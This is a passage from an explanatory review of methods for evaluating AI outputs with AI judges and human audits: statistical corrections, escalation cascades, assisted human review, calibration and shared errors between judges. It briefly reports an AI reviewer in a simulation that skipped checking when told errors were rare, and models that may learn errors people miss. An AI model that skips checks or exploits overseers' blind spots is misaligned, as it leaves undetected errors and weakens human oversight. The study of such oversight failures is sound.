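These models are old, but the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, so its limit of two still holds when newer judges evaluate newer models, unless judging is easier than the task. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to eight. In the worked example, a judge that missed 5% of bad outputs and flagged 1% of good ones would make each human label as useful as about 6.8 labels without a judge.

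Another way around the theorem is to accept a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and a version that treated high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels.

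### High agreement and wrong rankings

Developers often justify using an AI judge by its high rate of agreement with people. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge can still rank models in the wrong order.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the other 20 incorrectly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, for a true score of 85. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for a true score of 95. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks a model correct only when the model gives the same wrong answer. Model A does so 15 times, so the judge gives it a score of 95. Model B does so 5 times, so the judge gives it 85. The judge reverses the ranking because the better model disagrees with it more often.

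Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but the same effect showed up on MMLU. Llama-3-70B answered 79% of the questions correctly, yet its ranking of the top ten models was badly out of order.

If a judge agrees with people on a share r of cases, its estimate of a model's score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. The errors for two models can go in opposite directions, so the agreement rate alone guarantees the right order only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that is 30 points. Guaranteeing the order of two models that are 2 points apart would require more than 99% agreement. Many judges will do better than this worst case, but a developer can't tell from the agreement rate whether a particular judge does.

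Correcting each model's score with its own audit sample solves the problem, but every additional model needs more human labels. The developer could instead measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. In the worked example, the judge's reported rate is 0.05 + 0.75p when the true rate is p, so the developer can estimate p by subtracting 0.05 from the reported rate and dividing by 0.75. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

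The correction fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose a second model's bad outputs are subtler, and the judge catches only 60% of them instead of 80%. If 12% of its outputs are bad, the judge flags 11.6%, and the first model's correction turns this into 8.8%. The second model looks safer than the first, although it is more dangerous.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. He measures a judge's quality by J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is 0 for a judge that guesses. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for a Qwen model's answers but only 0.09 for a Gemma model's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to the other model gave a confident but wrong estimate of which model was better. This error is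 proportional to 1/J, so it is largest for weak judges.

A developer can check whether J is similar for the two models, but this requires human labels for both, which reduces the saving. Fiedler suggests that once a judge has proved stable across a set of models, the developer can reuse its error rates in later evaluations.

### Auditing some cases more than others

A simple random sample spends many human labels on easy cases that the AI judge gets right. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, propose sampling more heavily where the judge is likely to be wrong and then reweighting the results. If a case has a probability π of being audited, it contributes

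G + (H − G)/π if a person judges it, and G if not

and the estimate is the average over all cases. A case with a 4% chance of being audited counts 25 times when it is chosen, which makes up for the 24 similar cases that were not. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every case has some chance of being audited. This is an important difference from escalation, where confident cases have none.

The best audit probability π is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, capped at 1. For yes-or-no labels, the expected squared error is the chance that the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of the easy half of the cases and 16% of the hard half. The square roots are 0.1 and 0.4, so people should audit hard cases four times as often as easy ones. With the same number of human labels, this reduces the variance that comes from auditing by about 26% compared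 with auditing both halves equally often. If the judge were wrong on 8.5% of cases in both halves, varying the audit rate would not reduce the variance.

They also work out how many cases to audit if every case has the same chance. The best share is

√[(c_G/c_H) × m/(Var(H) − m)]

where c_G and c_H are the prices of AI and human labels and m is the average squared difference between the labels. In the worked example, m is 0.065 and the best share is 11%, so $1,000 should buy about 480 human labels and 4,200 AI labels. With the best λ, the standard error would be about 1.05 points. That is almost the same as with 450 and 10,000, so the exact split matters little here. When m is close to Var(H) or above it, the formula no longer applies and people should label everything. This happens for the improved model with 2% bad outputs, unless the developer gives the AI labels less weight.

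In one experiment, the researchers estimated how often GPT-4's responses beat Claude 2.1's on Chatbot Arena. Selective auditing was as accurate as using expensive labels alone, at about 40% of the budget. In a version with only the clearest and least clear cases, it needed about 50%. However, the expensive labels were verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not people's votes, and the cheap judge was a smaller model trained to predict those verdicts, so the two probably agreed more than a person and an AI judge would. The researchers also had other comparisons they could use to set the sampling rates in advance.

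A second dataset contained human judgments of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by the cited documents. On this dataset, selective auditing was only slightly better than auditing at a constant rate. Knowing the judge's actual errors would often have helped much more, so the difficulty was in predicting where those errors were.

Later results are mixed. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a smaller model to predict which test questions were most worth labeling, which reduced the number of labels needed on one benchmark from 200 to 144. But Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, usually got the narrowest confidence intervals when they audited at a nearly constant rate and mostly ignored the judge's uncertainty.

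### Sorting cases by the judge's score

A simpler method uses the AI judge's scores only to choose the sample that people label. The developer sorts the cases by score, divides them into ten groups, and has people label the same share of each group, so that the sample has the right mix of cases that look good and cases that look bad. To get the estimate, the developer averages the human labels within each group, then averages those results, weighting each by the group's size.

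Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this against more complicated methods, using existing human judgments from three sets of comparisons and 19 question-answering systems. Sampling without the groups made the mean squared error 7–62% higher on the comparisons and up to three times as high for some question-answering systems. A threefold gain exceeds Dorner and colleagues' limit, perhaps because checking whether a document supports an answer is easier than finding the answer.

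Once they had grouped the cases, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1–5%. They could calculate that correction only because they had all the human labels.

Moving human labels toward groups where the judge's scores seemed uncertain had much larger effects, reducing the error by 49.5% for one question-answering system and increasing it by 71.7% for another. In the second case, the judge gave scores of almost 1 to a group of answers that people accepted only 77% of the time. Because those scores suggested little uncertainty, the rule cut that group's human labels from 25 to 5, when the group needed more.

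When Liu and colleagues made the judges' probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests. Selective auditing, like escalation, therefore depends partly on whether the judge is less confident when it is wrong. A badly calibrated judge makes a properly weighted audit less precise, but in escalation it leaves mistakes that nobody measures. Auditing an equal share of each group seems the safer default until a developer has evidence that the judge's confidence is informative.

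### Correcting the labels used in training

The same idea can correct a training objective. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to DPO, in which each labeled pair contributes a loss, a number that is lower when the policy favors the preferred response. The corrected loss is

(average loss on the AI-labeled pairs) − (average over the audited pairs of the loss with the AI label minus the loss with the human label)

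When the person and the AI judge agree on a pair, that pair adds nothing to the correction. When they disagree, the correction cancels the push toward the AI judge's choice and adds one toward the person's.

If the audited pairs come from a different model than the AI-labeled ones, the developer weights each audited pair by how much more likely the model that produced the AI-labeled pairs was to write those two responses. If it was twice as likely to write each of them, the pair counts four times. This lets a developer use older human data, but the weights become unreliable when the two models write very different responses.

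To test the method, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in existing datasets, called the result AI labels, and restored the correct labels for a random 20% of pairs. In a more realistic test, a small Qwen model played the AI judge and a larger one played the human. The table shows how often each policy's responses won. The opponents differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

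| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from two Qwen models | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the summary and dialogue tests with flipped labels, the correction closed about 90% of the gap between the uncorrected policy and the one trained on correct labels. Random flips add noise without bias, however, and when the errors came from an actual model, the correction closed only about 60% of the gap. Xia and colleagues tested a second method that estimates preference probabilities directly. With labels from two language models that agreed 78% of the time, it raised the win rate on summaries from 77.6% to 79.0%, compared with 84.3% for training on correct labels.

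The experiments lack a more basic comparison with a policy trained only on the correctly labeled 20%. They therefore show that correcting the AI labels is better than trusting them, but not that using the AI labels is better than leaving them out.

### Many weak labels or a few good ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared good labels alone with mixtures of good and weak ones. They trained a language model, Llama-3 8B, to answer questions from standard tests. A much smaller model supplied the weak labels, and the good labels were the tests' own answers. For the mixtures, they trained on the weak labels first and then on the good ones, the order that Lee and colleagues suggested for AI and human labels but did not try.

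The $1 price for a good label and the 10-cent price for a weak one are hypothetical. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three tests on which random guessing would score 50%.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a very small budget, a developer can't buy enough good labels to teach the model much, so it is best to buy only weak ones. Buying only good labels is best when the budget is large enough to cover plenty of them, and a mixture works best in between. At $257, the best plan bought 90% weak labels, which each cost a tenth as much as a good one, so it spent roughly half the money on each kind.

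Choosing the good labels by uncertainty sampling raised accuracy at $257 from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, 256 or 1,024 good labels were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but they were enough to elicit most of the 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten good labels. If that pattern holds for today's much larger models, a developer training one for a task it already has the knowledge to do should often buy a few very careful labels and skip the cheap ones.

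It is less clear that the result applies to preference training. The questions had definite answers, and the larger models probably knew most of them already. In preference training, a policy has to learn what people want across a huge range of requests, and ten examples can't specify that. Human labels also cost only ten times as much as AI labels in this comparison. AI labels are now often a hundred times cheaper than human ones and much more accurate than the small model's, so they should be attractive over a wider range of budgets.

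### Removing bias without human labels

Because human labels are expensive, developers often try to correct known biases without them. They commonly fit a statistical model in which the judge's preference depends on both quality and length, then subtract the effect of length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (July 2026) that comparisons alone can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

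In such a model, each answer has an apparent quality of

θ + c × x

where θ is its true quality, x is its length and c is the judge's bias toward length. The judge's verdicts depend only on differences in this sum. Suppose one answer is one unit longer than another and its apparent quality is one point higher. The longer answer could be one point better with no bias at all, or the answers could be equally good and the judge could have a bias of one point per unit of length. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts, and this remains true however many answers the judge compares. In tests with real judges, collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c.

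Position bias is different, because swapping the same two answers reveals it.

The fitting software still gives a value for c, but it comes from an assumption built into the method, usually that longer answers are no better on average. When this is true, the correction can work well. On question sets designed to make the worse answer look attractive, correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o mini's agreement with the right answers from 58% to 86% on one set and from 63% to 80% on another, but the researchers used some of the right answers to fit that correction.

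When longer answers really are better, the correction makes the ranking less accurate. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, the ranking placed 52% of the best summaries at the top before the correction and 43% after it. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers, the share fell from 58% to 52%. The SummEval result is more convincing because Nectar's reference rankings came from GPT-4, which may favor long answers.

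To guard against this, Xu and colleagues propose turning the correction on only if it agrees with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this test never turned on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. The trials reused only 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. The test was also conservative. With 40 trusted comparisons, it turned the correction on in only 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant to quality.

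The developer can also write each answer in a short and a long version with the same content. The two versions are then equally good, so any preference between them measures the judge's bias without human labels. When the researchers did this, the same kinds of comparison that had revealed nothing about c gave a clear estimate of it. But someone has to check that the longer version adds nothing useful, and the method works only if the developer already suspects the bias and can deliberately vary the feature that triggers it.

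## Giving human judges AI assistance

The approaches so far ration human judgments because those judgments are expensive. A fifth approach keeps people as the judges and uses AI to help them judge faster or more accurately.

Even a modest improvement can be worth much more than the assistance costs. In the earlier escalation example, people judged 2,000 hard cases at $2 each and got 80% of them right. Assistance at ten cents a case would cost $200. If it halved the time per case, the developer would save $2,000 on human judgments. If it instead raised people's accuracy to 85%, it would prevent 100 errors that would have cost $5,000.

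Supporters also worry that unaided people will become less able to judge AI output. People struggle to spot every bug in a large program or every false statement in a long essay, and OpenAI has warned that models trained on unaided judgments may learn to make errors that people consistently miss.

### Four kinds of assistance

An AI assistant can write a critique, a list of possible flaws for a person to confirm or dismiss. This saves the person from searching for them, but may draw attention away from any flaws the list omits. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tried this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticize code. Contractors started from its critique, deleted or edited its comments, and sometimes added their own. They wrote more complete reviews than contractors without help, but caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone.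 Their main contribution was to remove some of the nonexistent bugs CriticGPT had reported.

OpenAI now uses AI to review every code change its staff propose internally. In a talk about that system, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz lists developers' over-reliance on it among the new risks.

An assistant can also gather evidence, such as quotes from web pages, and leave the verdict to the person. But it may miss a source that would have changed the person's mind.

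A third option is to propose a label for the person to confirm or change. This could save the most time, but it biases people most toward the AI's answer, because accepting it takes the least effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 crowdworkers tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The workers rejected 82% of figures with errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that broke a rule in the instructions. Workers who liked AI missed more errors. Every worker saw a proposed figure, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without one.

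Finally, an assistant can break a task into parts. OpenAI gave people AI-written chapter summaries to help them judge a summary of a whole book. This saves them a lot of reading, but a mistake in a chapter summary can carry over into their judgment.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried something similar with an AI agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Their interface listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. The 12 participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the researchers' studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

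### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of assistance for judging whether a sentence was factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

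The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotes, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

The human judges were crowdworkers screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web. Without assistance, individual workers were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote of several workers was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI judge.

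People did better than the AI judge, however, on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The AI judge was right on 60.5% of these, while the workers' majority answer was right on 71.3%. Escalating only these sentences to people raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%, higher than either people or the AI judge achieved alone.

The researchers then gave nine groups of workers different kinds of assistance and a tenth group none. The groups averaged 72 people. The table shows how often individual workers were right on the 280 sentences.

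| What workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two opposing AI arguments | 64.9% |

The other five groups saw different combinations of the reasoning, verdicts and confidence score. They did slightly better than the unassisted group, but only the search results with quotes gave a statistically significant improvement.

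The reason is that seeing the AI judge's reasoning and verdicts helped workers when the judge was right but hurt them when it was wrong. On sentences the judge got right, these workers reached 86% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for unassisted workers. On sentences it got wrong, their accuracy was roughly 45%, judging from the overall figure, compared with 61.5% without assistance. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. Workers who saw only search results and quotes were right 79.3% of the time when the judge was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, so this assistance helped in the first case and did no measurable harm in the second.

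Workers over-relied on the AI despite an on-screen warning that its information could be misleading. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not reduce this over-reliance. Showing the AI's verdict with reasoning or a confidence score caused significant over-reliance, but showing the verdict alone did not.

#### Practice and assistance

The researchers repeated the test of search results and quotes with 264 people, so that several judged each sentence. They later ran another round with more practiced workers. The table shows the accuracy on all 1,918 sentences when the AI judge decided the cases it was confident about and a majority vote of people decided the other 280.

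| Who judged the 280 low-confidence sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI judge | 87.7% |
| Unassisted people, first round | 89.3% |
| People with search results and quotes, second round | 91.3% |
| Unassisted people, later round | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotes, later round | 90.5% |
| People with all the AI's output, later round | 88.9% |

Practice, rather than the quotes, probably explains some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because people in the second round could have taken part before. By the later round, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and the quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing people everything, including the confidence score, reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so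 all the combined results may be slightly too high.

Even the best result required a lot of human work. Going from 87.7% to 91.3% removed about 69 errors. Workers made about 15 judgments an hour, and each of the 280 sentences needed five or six judgments, so the work took roughly 100 hours. That is about an hour and a half for each error removed.

### Matching the assistance to the cases

When people judged every sentence, assistance made them more accurate, but they still did worse than the AI judge. This is less surprising once we calculate the effect of each kind of assistance as the AI judge improves. The table shows the results for three levels of AI accuracy, assuming that people stay as accurate as they were on the 280 sentences, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

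| AI judge is right on | Person with quotes | Person with reasoning and verdicts | AI judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of cases | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% of cases | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| 88% of cases | 77% | 81% | 88% |

Showing people quotes works better than showing them the AI judge's verdicts if they receive only cases that are hard for the AI judge. If they receive every case, showing the verdicts works better because the verdicts are usually right, but in that case the developer would do better to accept the verdicts without asking anyone. Showing people the verdict is therefore almost never the best of the three options.

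These figures probably understate people's accuracy on easy cases. The pattern still matches Jain and colleagues' finding that some of the more directive kinds of assistance beat quotes when the AI was more confident, though the AI judge alone did even better. A developer should therefore decide which cases go to people before choosing how to assist those people, because testing the assistance on a random sample of cases could favor the wrong kind.

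*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found a similar trade-off among people reporting illegal online content. When the AI was right, people were accurate 86.7% of the time with a recommendation and explanation, and 82.0% with a tool meant to help them weigh the options themselves. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell less with that tool.

Having people check an accurate AI judge can add errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI judgments of teaching videos flagged 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and 10% of the correct judgments. Suppose an AI judge makes 100 errors in 1,000 labels, and every flag reverses a label. A reviewer with those rates would correct 44 errors and introduce 90, leaving 146 errors instead of 100. The review would reduce errors only if the AI judge were wrong on more than about 18.5% of cases.

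But assisted people can beat a strong AI when its claims are easy to check. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, people extracted information from eye patients' records. On the hardest items, such as complications after surgery, they were right 78.9% of the time without AI help and 95.6% with it, while the AI alone was right 92.6% of the time. A reviewer may overlook a complication in a long record but can usually confirm it once the AI points to it, which takes less judgment than deciding whether a disputed sentence is true.

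### Time saved

Every kind of assistance in the DeepMind study made people slower, probably because they had more to read. The clearest time savings come when reviewers are copying facts out of medical papers and an AI draft can show them where to look.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested having a Claude model extract data and a person check it during six real research reviews covering 63 studies. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* includes a pilot with two medical researchers, and *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a small randomized trial.

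| Study | Time with assistance | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | 41 minutes less per study (median) | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* | 83 seconds per item, down from 114 | 80% | 85% |
| *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* | 27.5 minutes, down from 34.5 (not statistically significant) | 100% | 100% |

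*AnnoABSA* (2026) reports that AI suggestions cut the time to label opinions in text by 30% in a small test. It cites earlier reductions in time of 36% for labeling X-ray images and 73% for finding propaganda in tweets.

Even if assistance cuts labeling time by 27%, a $1 human label still costs 73 cents, so a developer has to choose which human judgments to buy.

A shorter review can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) simulated this with an AI model as the reviewer. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Compared with a reviewer given the true rate, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of later repairs. A real person might behave differently, but the example shows why a developer should count the harm from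 missed errors as well as the minutes saved.

### Whether assisted labels are independent

An audit works only if people judge the cases without being influenced by the AI judge. In the worked example, independent human labels would show that the AI judge's figure of 12.5% is 2.5 points too high. If people instead see the AI's verdicts and leave half of its mistakes uncorrected, the measured error is only 1.25 points, and the "corrected" estimate is 11.25% instead of 10%. The estimate also looks more precise than it should, because people and the AI judge disagree half as often.

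Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how large this effect can be. Crowdworkers read excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The researchers scored GPT-4's labels against the crowd's using F1, a measure of overlap on which 1 is perfect. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

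The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the speakers. Unassisted crowds found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while assisted crowds found 19. Assisted workers felt more confident in their answers but were no faster, possibly in part because they answered an extra question about the suggestions.

Having several people judge each case does not solve the problem if they all see the same AI assistance. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is a tiny test. In Amin and colleagues' formula, shared assistance would raise γ, the correlation between people's errors, so adding people would remove less of the error.

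Assisted labels may still be more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the labels with, and a worker choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people rechecked cases where an AI model disagreed with earlier human labels, and found that the earlier labelers had often missed about half the examples of a category, some of which the AI had caught. Assisted labels could be good training data but a poor test of the AI that helped produce them.

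A dataset's description may not make clear whether its labels are independent. Liu and colleagues call their labels human annotation even when annotators used AI assistants, though they forbid annotators to rely on the assistants completely. They used these labels to choose between versions of a reward model trained on AI labels. Mistakes shared by the assistants and the AI judges could have gone unnoticed at that stage, although the final tests used outside benchmarks.

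One remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* did. This preserves an independent label for each case and shows when the AI changed someone's mind. People still have to judge every case themselves, so this can improve accuracy but doesn't save time.

A cheaper remedy is to have people judge a random share of the cases without assistance. Suppose they disagree with the AI judge on 20% of 200 cases when they work alone, but on only 8% of another 200 when they see its verdicts. With random assignment, a 12-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the developer can conclude that the assistance is changing people's answers. Experts would have to rejudge some of the cases to show whether the changes were improvements. At $2 each, the 200 unassisted labels cost $400, and the developer can also use them as the audit sample.

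## Whether an AI judge's confidence reveals its errors

Escalation catches only the errors an AI judge is unsure about, while a random audit also measures the errors it makes confidently. Supporters of escalation and of audits therefore disagree largely about how many of the judge's errors are confident, which a developer can measure.

### Separation and calibration

A judge is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident, and likewise at every other level. Calibration isn't enough for choosing which cases to review, which requires the judge's confidence to be higher on its right verdicts than on its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, called "separation" here, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This is the measure that Jung and colleagues raised from 64%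 to 72%.

Suppose an AI judge decides 1,000 cases, gets 800 right, and is 80% confident on every case. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which cases it got wrong. A developer who can afford 300 human reviews therefore has to pick the cases at random and will find about 60 of the 200 errors.

Judge B is 99% confident on 700 cases and gets 686 of them right. It is 95% confident on the other 300 but gets only 114 (38%) right, so it is very poorly calibrated. But reviewing those 300 cases would catch 186 of its 200 errors. Judge B's separation is 89%, compared with 50% for Judge A.

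Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that rescaling a judge's scores without changing their order can fix its calibration but doesn't change its separation. Separation is enough for a developer who sets the threshold with human labels, as in *Trust or Escalate*, but a developer who applies the cost rule directly also needs calibration, because a threshold of 0.86 is correct only if judgments scored 0.86 are right 86% of the time.

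A model's confidence can often help identify its errors even when it is too high on average. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to answer hard questions about images and text and state their confidence. All eight were overconfident on average, one by almost 60 percentage points, but their more confident answers were generally more accurate.

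### JEV and GPT-6

*JEV-as-a-Judge* provides the most detailed evidence for escalation. JEV is a commercial model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The researchers used the highest of these probabilities as JEV's confidence. In their tests, JEV cost 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments, while GPT-6 Astra, the stronger judge, cost $12.18.

| Workload | JEV's accuracy | GPT-6's accuracy | JEV's separation |
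|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 88% |
| Answers checked against supplied evidence (HaluEval) | 87.3% | 88.4% | 83% |
| Hard questions on knowledge, logic, math and code (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% | 73% |
| Subtle errors, both answers in the same style (RM-Bench) | 85.4% | 91.8% | 84% |
| Subtle errors, wrong answer more elaborate (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 90.1% | 76% |
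| Free text with nothing to check it against | 53.5% | not tested | 50% |

On the first three workloads combined, JEV was at least 90% confident on 3,744 cases, and on those it was about as accurate as GPT-6 (94.7% against 94.4%). On the other 1,106 cases, JEV was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for GPT-6. JEV's low confidence therefore helped identify the cases where it was worth paying more for GPT-6.

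The researchers chose a confidence threshold of 90% using 96 pairs of responses, then tested it unchanged on 1,610 others from RewardBench and JudgeBench. JEV passed 31.5% of these to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs it had gotten wrong. Together, the two models were right on 93.4% of pairs, slightly more than GPT-6 alone (92.5%), at 41% of the cost. Most of the saving came from the ordinary preference pairs. On JudgeBench, JEV passed 65% of pairs to GPT-6, and the saving was only a third.

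They then ran the cascade live on 570 pairs from two new sets of hard questions, after using 100 labeled pairs per set to choose a threshold. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of the pairs, while the cascade and GPT-6 alone were both right on 90.2%. But JEV passed 74% of pairs to GPT-6, so the cost per 1,000 pairs fell only from $16.60 to $12.50. When a weak judge can't save much money, escalation should at least preserve accuracy, as it did here.

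The cascade also needs a second judge that is right where the first is wrong. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong. GPT-6 was wrong on only 24 of the 350 pairs overall, so if the two judges erred independently, we would expect them to share about 5 errors rather than 15. But 15 is still few enough for escalation to help a great deal.

JEV's confidence was a poorer guide to its errors when something about the case misled it. Among pairs where JEV was at least 90% confident, it erred on 7.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was. The separation was only 57% on pairs that tested explicit formatting instructions. On free text with no reference, JEV's average confidence was 91%, although it was right barely more than half the time. GPT-5.4 did little better, with 96% confidence and 56% accuracy, so no confidence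 threshold would make either judge reliable on such text.

A more accurate judge also does not necessarily have better separation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge on RewardBench, but it had at least 90% confidence in 53% of its errors there, compared with 21% for JEV. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities raised Gemini's separation on preference pairs from 82% to 91%. The averaging made almost no difference for JEV, because nearly all of its verdicts that changed with the order had low confidence.

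### Errors that judges share

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reaches a much less favorable conclusion about the same judge, JEV. It tested JEV on rubrics for essays, dialogue and other writing, with human ratings as the correct answers. On the seven sets where most criteria had several levels, JEV's separation was between 57% and 70% on six and 49% on the seventh, a set of essays by English learners.

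On 84 of JEV's most confident errors, 12 from each of these sets, three other language models repeated the error about 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent of JEV's, they would have done so about half the time. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade that started with JEV and passed cases to these models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, although many cut costs by more than half.

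The contrast with the 15 shared errors out of 75 is large, but one study covered all of JEV's errors and the other only the most confident ones. The tasks also differed, since JudgeBench questions have definite answers that GPT-6 can work out by reasoning, while an essay's rating depends on how strict the raters are. Human raters gave the essays one of the top two levels 36% of the time, but JEV and the three models each did so at most 4% of the time, and a second judge that is equally strict can't correct that. Some of the confident "errors" may also be matters of opinion, since the raters disagreed in most of the cases that had several raters.

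Language models often make the same errors. Two accurate judges will agree often because both are usually right, so researchers look for more agreement than the judges' accuracy alone would produce. If two judges are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5.

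*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) applied a refined version of this measure to 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern and also found that models from the same developer shared more errors.

Similarity between a judge and the model it grades is also a problem. In Goel and colleagues' tests, judges gave higher scores to models that shared their mistakes, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A judge that would have made the same mistake as the model it grades is unlikely to detect it or to have low confidence in its verdict.

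The pattern is strong in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges with that correlation each err on 8% of cases, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

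This weakens a popular substitute for confidence, which is to ask several judges and trust the verdict if they agree. The number of independent judges that would give as much information about the average error rate is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

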